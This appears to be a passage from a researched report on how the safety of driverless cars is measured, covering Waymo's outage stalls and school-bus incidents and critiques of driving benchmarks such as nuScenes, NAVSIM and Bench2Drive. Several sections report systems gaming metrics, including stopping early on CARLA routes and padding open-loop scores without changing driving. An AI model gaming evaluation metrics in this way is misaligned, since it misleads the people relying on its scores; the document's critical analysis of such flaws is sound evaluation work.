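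When many driverless cars stop at once, they can worsen congestion even if nobody is hurt. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human helper that it is safe to proceed, and wait until someone answers. Waymo reported that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, so answers took longer. Some cars stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

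Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, and emergency workers moved two cars themselves. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that its cars handled most dark signals correctly.

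Both points are reasonable, but an average would still have been little help in predicting what happened that evening. At the 2026 rate, Waymo's whole Californian fleet would have had about 1,300 stops with remote help on a typical day that December. The constant-rate formula assumes that failures are independent, but that evening hundreds of cars met the same problem and depended on the same small group of helpers. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests for help and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power.

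### School buses and emergency vehicles

A car can also make a dangerous mistake without stopping or crashing. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has extended its stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that a Waymo passed such a bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Techyes reported that this happened in Austin. The NTSB and NHTSA have begun investigating several incidents in which Waymos passed buses while students were getting on or off, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*.

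The Austin case weakens the industry's assurance that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator's office that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo made the weaker claim that its system "can" reject suggestions, but in Austin the system evidently accepted a wrong one.

The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or a helper without an American driving licence was to blame. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and the office cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But a helper who answers a question from a stationary car can work with a much slower connection than one who steers. The incorrect answer is the more serious problem, and the NTSB's finding, as the office describes it, doesn't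 explain what caused the error.

Illegally passing a stopped school bus adds nothing to the injury rate if no child is in the way. Waymo could therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still obey this law less reliably. Testing that would require knowing how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting unexpected situations as Waymo expanded to 15 cities. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported that federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency workers were under discussion by July 2026. Since that month, California has required companies to maintain an emergency telephone line and equip each driverless car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator, according to a California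 Legislature analysis. These measures may shorten blockages, and the DMV's new reports on immobilized cars should provide some information about how often blockages occur.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, it began offering some rides there without this safety monitor. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla started with an employee in the driver's seat, so that service was driver assistance with a paid driver. Rides and crashes from these arrangements should therefore be counted separately.

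By the end of September 2026, Tesla's service had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, about as far as Waymo's fleet drives in four days. If all those miles had been in Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for the city, and a system as safe as Waymo's would have had about one. A full count of Tesla's injury crashes on unsupervised miles could therefore show that its system is much worse than human drivers, but the count would be too small to show whether it is as safe as Waymo's. Tesla's easier routes would also give it an advantage in both comparisons.

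Most of Waymo's American competitors are smaller. According to Platform Aeronaut, Zoox gave 13,386 rides in California in June 2026, about 1% as many as Waymo, and its vehicles drove 57% of their miles without passengers.

Waymo's closest rival in scale is Baidu's Apollo Go in China, which reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025, when Waymo was giving about 275,000 in California alone. Ride numbers don't measure how much help the cars receive, and the two countries have had different rules on remote staffing. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the requirement. A Chinese fleet under the old rule therefore needed about 14 times as many remote staff per car as Waymo had on duty in early 2026, regardless of how often its cars needed help.

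## Benchmarks built from recorded drives

Most university researchers don't have a fleet of self-driving cars, so they usually test driving models on public recordings, which let every laboratory use the same scenes. Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly, but much of the early progress came on a test that a model could pass without any sensor data about the road.

### The nuScenes planning test

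nuScenes is a set of about 1,000 scenes from cars that drove with cameras and laser scanners, mainly in Boston and Singapore. Its makers designed it to test how well software detects objects, and researchers later adopted it as a test of planning. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, describe how the planning test works. The model receives the recorded scene and usually a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. It then proposes where the car should be at half-second intervals over the next three seconds.

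The test produces two scores. The distance error is the average gap between the proposed positions and the human driver's. For the collision rate, the test places a car-sized box at each proposed position and checks whether it overlaps with a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist. The human driver keeps that speed and moves 3.5 metres left to overtake. One model brakes gently and stays behind the cyclist, which is equally safe. Another model stays half a metre to the left of the human's path, which puts its wheels on a traffic island.

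| Time | Human: forward, left | Model that follows the cyclist | Its error | Error of the model that hits the island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 m, 0.5 m | 9 m, 0 m | 1.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 20 m, 2 m | 16 m, 0 m | 4.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 30 m, 3.5 m | 21 m, 0 m | 9.7 m | 0.5 m |
| Average | | | 5.1 m | 0.5 m |

The dangerous path has a tenth of the safe path's error. It also has a collision rate of zero, because the metric counts collisions with vehicles and pedestrians but not with traffic islands.

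### Models without cameras

Zhai and colleagues tested whether a model could do well without any information about the car's surroundings. They trained a small neural network on 21 numbers: the car's path over the previous four frames, its speed and acceleration, and the driving command. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base and 1.03 for UniAD, both leading camera-based systems. Its collision rate was 0.19%, slightly worse than VAD-Base's 0.14%, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

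Researchers derive the command from the path the human went on to take, so it contains part of the answer. If the car moved more than two metres to one side within three seconds, the command is to turn. Adding the command reduced the network's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the past path, since a human driver had produced it. They also scored every model with the same program and added a measure of how often the proposed path hits a kerb.

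| Model | Distance error | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP: the car's own motion and the command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD-Base, given blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
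| The same VAD-Base, given half the true speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD-Base without the car's own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Replacing VAD-Base's images with blank ones added only 9 centimetres to its error, although it could no longer detect anything. Halving its speed input added almost 3 metres. The system had evidently learned to continue the car's current motion, which usually works on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data show a car driving straight ahead.

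The kerb measure separates the models better, but a model can improve its score by planning to barely move. When Li and colleagues set VAD-Base's speed input to zero, it planned almost no movement and hit kerbs only half as often as usual. A change that improves one measure can also worsen another. UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts its path to avoid other road users, reduced its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

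Published nuScenes scores are also hard to compare. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that VAD's code calculates distance error and collision rate differently from UniAD's. The usual collision check divides the scene into squares half a metre wide, and Zhai and colleagues found that this coarse grid wrongly flagged about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions. The check can't reliably rank systems whose collision rates differ by 0.05 percentage points.

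A falling error on nuScenes thus shows that a model is getting better at predicting where a human driver will go in the next three seconds, mostly on straight roads. This improvement is no reason to expect more miles between disengagements.

### When open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

nuPlan, a later benchmark with 1,300 hours of recorded driving, made it possible to score the same planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planners receive exact maps and the true positions of other road users, so the benchmark tests decisions and not vision. In the closed-loop tests, the planner controls a simulated car while other traffic either replays its recorded motion or reacts to the car.

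*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, simple rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
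| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rules plus a short simulation of 15 options | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it did badly in the open-loop test and well in the closed-loop test. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it controlled the car, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

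PDM-Hybrid shows that a higher open-loop score need not mean better driving. It takes PDM-Closed's plan and changes only the part beyond the first two seconds, which the simulated car's controller never uses. It therefore drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, but its open-loop score is twice as high. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged all three scores.

nuPlan's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also found that learned planners did best in open-loop tests and rule-based ones in closed-loop tests. It warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting traffic follows similar rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since IDM also beat every purely learned planner in Dauner and colleagues' table when the traffic only replayed its recorded motion.

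In reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92 and the recorded human path scores 80. This lead is not evidence of superhuman driving, because the human path stays fixed even when other cars behave differently than they did on the day, and PDM-Closed chooses its actions with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's.

Later work with more planners found almost no correlation between distance errors and closed-loop scores, rather than the negative correlation found earlier. Either way, a researcher can't use distance errors to predict which planner will drive better, even in a simulator.

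### NAVSIM's short simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between the two kinds of test. A model sees real sensor data once and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while other road users repeat their recorded motion, and the benchmark scores what happens instead of the distance from the human's path:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

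NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time gap to other road users, and C is 1 if the ride is smooth.

This reverses the ranking in the cyclist example. If PDM-Closed could safely have covered 30 metres, the car that waited behind the cyclist made 70% of the possible progress and scores (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.88. The car that hit the traffic island scores zero because it left the drivable area.

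NAVSIM also removes easy scenes. Holding speed and direction constant scored 79% on the full dataset but about 21% on the 12,000 samples left in the test set. A model given only the car's own motion and the command scored 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser, one of the two best camera-based systems at launch. Information about the road therefore matters on NAVSIM, unlike on nuScenes. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, scored 91.3, closing about two thirds of the gap between TransFuser and the human score of 94.8.

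That human score is a poor threshold for human-level driving. The benchmark excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. Any collision, unsafe gap or departure from the road puts a score below 0.8, so the human drivers in the remaining scenes have perfect marks for safety. They lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5% of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could achieve, so a system could beat the human score just by driving a little faster.

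NAVSIM scores also can't be converted into miles between failures, because the scenes are unusually difficult and a real car can revise its plan many times in the four seconds each scene lasts. TransFuser's collision subscore of 97.7% means it caused a collision in at least 2.3% of scenes, or about once every three minutes of such driving, which is too often for any company to test a car on public roads.

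Even a perfect score would provide little evidence about rare failures. The 12,000 test samples contain at most 13 hours of driving, or about 400 miles at 30 miles per hour. That is a small fraction of the distance Waymo's test cars averaged between disengagements in the late 2010s.

A higher NAVSIM score is still better evidence than a lower distance error, because it means a model's four-second plans avoid more collisions and stay on the road more often. But the original score does not account for traffic lights and stop signs. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM alongside closed-loop tests, notes that NAVSIM does not capture long interactions or errors that build up over time.

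### Testing recovery with synthetic views

To test whether a model can recover from its own errors, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to NAVSIM. They reconstructed each recorded scene in three dimensions and generated images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The model plans again from each of these positions. Those closest to where its first plan ended count the most:

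final score = first-stage score × weighted average of second-stage scores

The score for each stage now also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and ignores a violation if the human driver committed it too. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but it can also excuse bad driving if the human made the same mistake.

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with closed-loop scores from nuPlan's simulator for 83 planners. It explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best one-stage score, and needed a sixth as many planning steps as the full simulation. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the two-stage score predicts performance on real roads. The planners received true positions instead of images, so the comparison does not test the synthetic views.

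A separate experiment distinguished the effect of synthetic images from the effect of being off course. A camera-based model called LTF scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on synthetic images from the same positions, but only 44.2 on synthetic images from displaced positions. The drop therefore came mainly from being off course, not from the image quality.

| Model | Original NAVSIM, 2024 | Two-stage version, March 2026 |
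|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| The car's own motion and the command only | 65.6 | 14.1 |
| LTF | 83.8 | 25.1 |
| Best model using sensor data | 91.3 (Hydra-MDP) | 54.5 (DrivoR) |
| PDM-Closed, given true positions | – | 56.6 |
| Human | 94.8 | – |

The two columns are on different scales. The second uses harder scenes and multiplies the scores from two stages, so a system that scored 74 in both would get about 55. In the second column, DrivoR scores higher than LTF largely because it stayed on the road more often, in 91.6% of second-stage cases compared with 70.2% for LTF. But DrivoR also made less progress, so part of its gain may come from more cautious driving.

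Researchers don't always run both stages. Cao and colleagues advise against reporting the extended score on the old test set without the second stage, but *Latent-WAM++* (2026) uses that set, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes one-stage and two-stage versions under the same name. A score in the 80s or 90s may therefore come from a test that never put the car off course.

### Waymo's dataset of rare situations

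Ordinary recordings contain few of the situations in which driverless cars struggle. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) provides 4,021 segments that Waymo selected because they show rare events, such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. From one set of 6.4 million miles, Waymo's software picked out 6,888 miles as candidates, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. The final selection represents about 0.03% of driving.

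NAVSIM's score works poorly in such cases. Calculating it requires the exact position of every obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds, and a car that leaves the road to avoid an accident scores zero. Xu and colleagues instead asked trained raters to grade three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path must qualify as safe and feasible.

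The model's path earns a rater's grade if it is close enough to the graded path after three and five seconds. At higher speeds, the three-second limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. Beyond them, the score falls steeply:

score = rater's grade × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the model's error divided by the limit, in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. If the model's error relative to a path graded 10 is 20% over the limit, it scores 6.3. The model's final score is the best result from the three graded paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

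The best entry in 2025, Poutine, scored 7.99, while the other models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.78. Poutine's developers trained it to maximise this score. Xu and colleagues consider this a major reason for its lead over AutoVLA, a similar model trained to reduce its distance error. There is no human score for comparison. Even a model that always matched the raters' favourite path would score below 10, because the raters graded some of those paths as low as 6.

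Because the minimum score is 4, bad plans can also score the same as unusual ones. A model that turns right when every graded path turns left gets a 4, and so would one that drives into a pedestrian if no graded path were nearby. A higher average means a model chooses paths raters like in more of these rare situations, but it doesn't show how often its other choices would injure someone.

The car's own motion may also help models, as it did on nuScenes. Xu and colleagues told the people who selected the moment for each test to choose one when the recorded car had already begun to respond. If the car has started braking, its speed and acceleration may reveal part of the right answer. Testing a model without camera images would show how much this helps.

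The dataset is still an open-loop test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of recent methods, treats scores on nuScenes and Waymo's dataset as supplementary evidence because they can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

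## Simulated routes: CARLA and Bench2Drive

A simulator can test a whole route in closed loop, while benchmarks built from recorded drives evaluate plans only a few seconds long. Most university researchers use CARLA, an open-source simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA* for training and testing urban driving systems. It provides streets, buildings and vehicles, and researchers choose the weather and the car's sensors.

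On Bench2Drive, the most widely used CARLA benchmark, the best system failed 67% of the routes in 2024 and 7% in late 2026. Systems do much worse when the routes are longer or the hazards are new.

### How CARLA scores a drive

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which systems drive set routes through simulated towns. The car receives a list of points to pass, which may be hundreds of metres apart, and meets staged hazards such as merging traffic, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Each route gets a score from 0 to 100:

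driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty

The penalty starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. Since March 2025, CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has used a different formula, which adds up a coefficient for each infraction:

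penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients)

| Infraction | Version 2.0: factor | Version 2.1: coefficient | Version 2.1: score for a finished route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71 |
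| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 |

Suppose a car runs a red light, later hits another vehicle and then finishes its route. Under version 2.0, it scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42. Under version 2.1, it scores 100 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70), or about 48. The two versions give similar scores for one or two infractions but very different ones for ten.

The organisers changed the formula because participants had found that they could score more by stopping early. According to the CARLA Leaderboard, the best strategy was to end the simulation after a certain share of the route, since each further infraction could lower the score by more than the extra distance raised it. The next table shows the effect for an imaginary system that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route.

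| Share of route driven | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old formula, this system scores 12 times as much for parking after a fifth of the route as for finishing it. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the same effect. On routes averaging 12 km, a model called TFv5 completed 50% of the distance and scored 1.08. When its training included the test town, it completed 69% and scored 0.96.

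The new formula removes the advantage of stopping early when infractions are spread evenly along the route, but stopping early can still score higher in other cases. For example, a car that has driven 90% of a route perfectly and is about to hit another vehicle scores 90 if it stops for good, but 59 if it hits the vehicle and finishes the route.

### Bench2Drive's scores since 2024

One bad junction on a long route can ruin the score, and researchers may not be able to tell which skill a system lacks. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore built Bench2Drive from 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one staged hazard. There are 44 types of hazard, with five routes for each. Bench2Drive uses the version 2.0 penalties and reports the average driving score and the success rate, which is the share of routes a system finishes without an infraction.

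The success rate is more informative than the driving score. A system that finished every route but hit one pedestrian on each would have a driving score of 50, higher than UniAD's 45.8, but a success rate of zero.

The table lists some of the best results. The date for SimLingo is that of the conference where its developers presented it. The November 2026 result comes from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows are rule-based drivers that researchers use to produce training data. These drivers receive the true position and speed of everything around them.

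| Date | System | Driving score | Success rate | Failed routes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | DriveAdapter | 64.2 | 33.1% | 147 |
| June 2025 | SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3% | 72 |
| December 2025 | TFv6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 29 |
| November 2026 | AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 97.7 | 92.7% | 16 |
| – | PDM-Lite, full knowledge | 97.0 | 92.3% | 17 |
| – | LEAD expert, full knowledge | 96.8 | 96.6% | 7 |

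The failure rate halved about every nine months between June 2024 and November 2026, by the two-reading formula. The halving time was under eight months until December 2025 and about 13 months after that.

Even the slower rate depends on ROSE-Drive's result, which partly reflects tuning on the benchmark. ROSE-Drive leaves the driving model, AutoMoT, unchanged and adds software modules for tasks such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge. Coding agents revised these modules using records of Bench2Drive runs. Without the modules, AutoMoT succeeded on 75.5% of the routes.

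Only ROSE-Drive has beaten the table's best success rate as of December 2025. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) claimed the best results to date, with a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 85.5%, but its comparison omits TFv6, which had done slightly better 11 months earlier. Bench2Drive's own list of results also omits TFv6 and puts AlignDrive first, with 89.1.

Part of the earlier progress came from better demonstrations. Most of these models learn to imitate a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulated scene, which may brake for a pedestrian the model's cameras cannot see. Nguyen and colleagues made their rule-based driver ignore such hidden road users and leave larger safety margins. Training TFv5 on the new demonstrations raised its driving score from 83.6 to 84.9. Changes to how the model receives its route then raised the score to 89.3, and more data,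 a larger image network and additional sensors raised it to 95.2.

Bench2Drive is close to its ceiling. The best system failed one route fewer than PDM-Lite, which makes no perception errors. The LEAD expert shows that some of the remaining routes are solvable, but too few remain to distinguish between good systems. If the 220 routes are a random sample of such hazards, a measured success rate of 92.7% is consistent with a true rate from about 88% to 96%.

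Bench2Drive's makers have also released a new set of 220 routes with the same 44 hazard types. AutoMoT's success rate without ROSE-Drive falls from 75.5% on the old routes to 66.4% on the new ones, while SimLingo's rises from 67.3% to 70.5%. The LEAD expert drops from 96.6% to 87.3%. A gap of a few points between two systems may therefore depend on which routes the benchmark uses.

### Longer routes

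Longest6, another CARLA benchmark, has 36 routes of about 2 km. TFv6 scores 62 on it and PDM-Lite scores 73. ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's score from 25 to 52, although its agents had not tuned the added modules on these routes. The modules therefore help beyond the routes used for tuning, but 52 is below the 62 that TFv6 had reached a year earlier.

A model's score on short routes can be a poor predictor of its score on longer ones. HiP-AD slightly outscored SimLingo on Bench2Drive's short routes, 86.8 to 85.1, but scored 7 to SimLingo's 22 on the longer routes of Longest6. Nguyen and colleagues note that HiP-AD's training data had been optimised for Bench2Drive.

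The chance of handling every hazard on a route also falls quickly as the number of hazards grows. The 12-km routes on which TFv5 scored about 1 have roughly 100 hazards each. If a system has an 86.8% chance of handling each hazard, independent of the others, its chance of handling 100 in a row is less than one in a million. To have a 50% chance, it would need to handle 99.3% of hazards.

### When a higher score means worse driving

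The driving score can reward the wrong decision. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested systems in a scenario where two parked cars were too close together for a car to pass between them. One system hit the cars as it pushed through and averaged 52.2. The systems that correctly stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because they received credit only for the part of the route they had completed.

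The model also doesn't do all of the driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a model's planned path into steering, sometimes ignores the plan and steers towards the next navigation point instead. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of frames. They switched this feature off and tested UniAD and VAD on a 10-route subset that developers often use.

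| System | Driving score, default controller | Driving score, model always steers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed, no sensors, steers to the next navigation point | 48.6 | – |
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |

UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero. With the default controller, both systems had scored within five points of a program with no view of its surroundings. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues conclude that scores obtained with this controller can't be compared between models. They applied the correction only to these two older systems, so it's unclear how much it would change today's leading scores.

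Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this score almost entirely measures how long a car stands still, and that the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models.

Settings outside the trained model can also affect results. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a modified UniAD that scores possible speeds for safety and selects one. Changing the selection rule, with no further training, changed its success rate from 40.5% to 49.1%, a difference of 19 routes.

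Training the same model again gives different results, because training starts from random values. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version of TFv6 three times. The success rate of one version varied by about 3.6 percentage points, or eight routes, while that of their best version varied by only 0.7 points. At the time, the best and fifth-best published systems on Bench2Drive were about two driving-score points apart, so a single training run was weak evidence for ranking them.

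### New hazards and new towns

Developers know all 44 of Bench2Drive's hazard types and can generate as much training data for them as they like in the same simulator. The other road users follow scripts, and CARLA has only a small set of vehicles and objects. A model could therefore do well by learning what these particular hazards look like and when they appear.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA hazard and the other a changed version, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian or a vehicle parked at an unusual angle. The 17 new scenario types include harmless changes that the car should ignore, such as a traffic cone in the next lane.

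| System | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, changed | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 1.5 times |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 2.2 times |
| TransFuser++ (TFv5) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 1.8 times |
| PlanT 2.0, given true positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 2.8 times |

Across the seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The increase in failures matters more for a forecast. PlanT 2.0 failed nearly three times as often on the changed routes as on the familiar ones. At the benchmark's average pace of improvement, making up that difference would take 13 or 14 months.

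When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0's combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 69.5%. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, so poor vision cannot explain the drop. TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road in one test but still planned to drive at full speed. A wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a street, reduced the combined scores of all four systems in the table from around 100 to zero.

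The rule-based driver's success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes are solvable. The result doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rules to cover the new hazards.

Changing the town has an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested TFv6 on the 12-km routes, which are all in Town13, using a version of the driving score that adjusts its penalty according to distance. TFv6 scored 14.7 when its training included Town13 and 4.0 when it did not, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Bench2Drive can't be used to measure this weakness, because its towns also appear in the training data.

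### How rare a failure the routes can reveal

A full run of Bench2Drive covers about 33 km, or 20 miles. In the areas that IIHS studied, human drivers had one police-reportable crash about every 246,000 miles, roughly 12,000 times that distance. Even after a run with no failures, the constant-rate formula gives 95% confidence only that the system fails less than once every 7 miles of such driving. Repeating the same 220 routes would add little evidence, because a system that has learned to pass them will mostly pass them again.

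This comparison is too harsh, since each route contains a hazard that an ordinary mile usually doesn't. If a driver meets one such hazard every 10 miles, the 220 routes would represent 2,200 miles of ordinary driving, and a perfect run would show less than one failure per 730 miles. That is still well short of the 1,950 miles that Tesla's volunteers averaged between critical disengagements on version 14, though the two kinds of failure differ.

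Bench2Drive is therefore useful for finding systems that fail on more than 1 or 2% of staged hazards. It can't distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 hazards from one that fails once in 100,000, and a driverless taxi service needs to know which it has.

### What the benchmarks do well

For weak systems, closed-loop routes are a far better measure than distance errors on recorded drives. Zhai and colleagues' network, which uses no cameras, had a smaller error than UniAD on nuScenes but scored 18.1 on Bench2Drive's original routes, compared with UniAD's 45.8. On the new set, their driving scores were close, at 35.4 and 38.7, but UniAD completed 19% of routes without an infraction and the network completed none.

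CARLA also allows experiments that nobody could run on a road. Gerstenecker and colleagues could replace a pedestrian with an animal while keeping the street and traffic the same, so they could isolate the cause of a failure. Researchers can stage a collision course hundreds of times without endangering anyone, and other laboratories can repeat the test with the same open-source software.

A university can afford to train and test a driving system in CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues trained TFv6 on four GPUs in about a week, and the CARLA Leaderboard evaluates up to 20 submissions per team each month for free.

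There is some evidence that skills learned in CARLA carry over to real images. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA data to the training of a camera-only version of TFv6, its score rose from 28.3 to 31.4 on the two-stage NAVSIM test and from 7.51 to 7.76 on Waymo's dataset of rare situations. The gains are small and come from training the model to recognise objects and road layouts, not to copy the simulated driver's decisions. Neither test involves driving a real car, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work.

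## What a simulated mile can show

Bench2Drive's 220 routes add up to only 20 miles, but the largest driving simulators can cover a billion miles in ten days. That would easily meet the mileages Kalra and Paddock calculated for safety claims if simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones. That depends on how well the simulator reproduces what the car would see, what other people would do and how often dangerous situations arise. Simulation is good for finding faults and testing situations too dangerous to stage on a road, but there is much less evidence that it can predict a crash rate.

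### Self-play at large scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system trained at Apple without any recordings of human driving. The system learned through self-play, which means practising against copies of itself, a method that had already worked for board games such as Go.

The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalised for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The size of each reward varies at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users temporarily blind to other vehicles and makes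 up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

Training covered 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles), or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It cost less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. Many difficult skills, such as merging three streams of traffic without traffic lights, became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km.

The system beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recordings) without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reacting traffic, compared with 92 for PDM-Closed. Its CARLA result isn't comparable with those of camera-based systems, because the system received the exact positions of other road users.

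### Why 17.5 years between incidents is not a road figure

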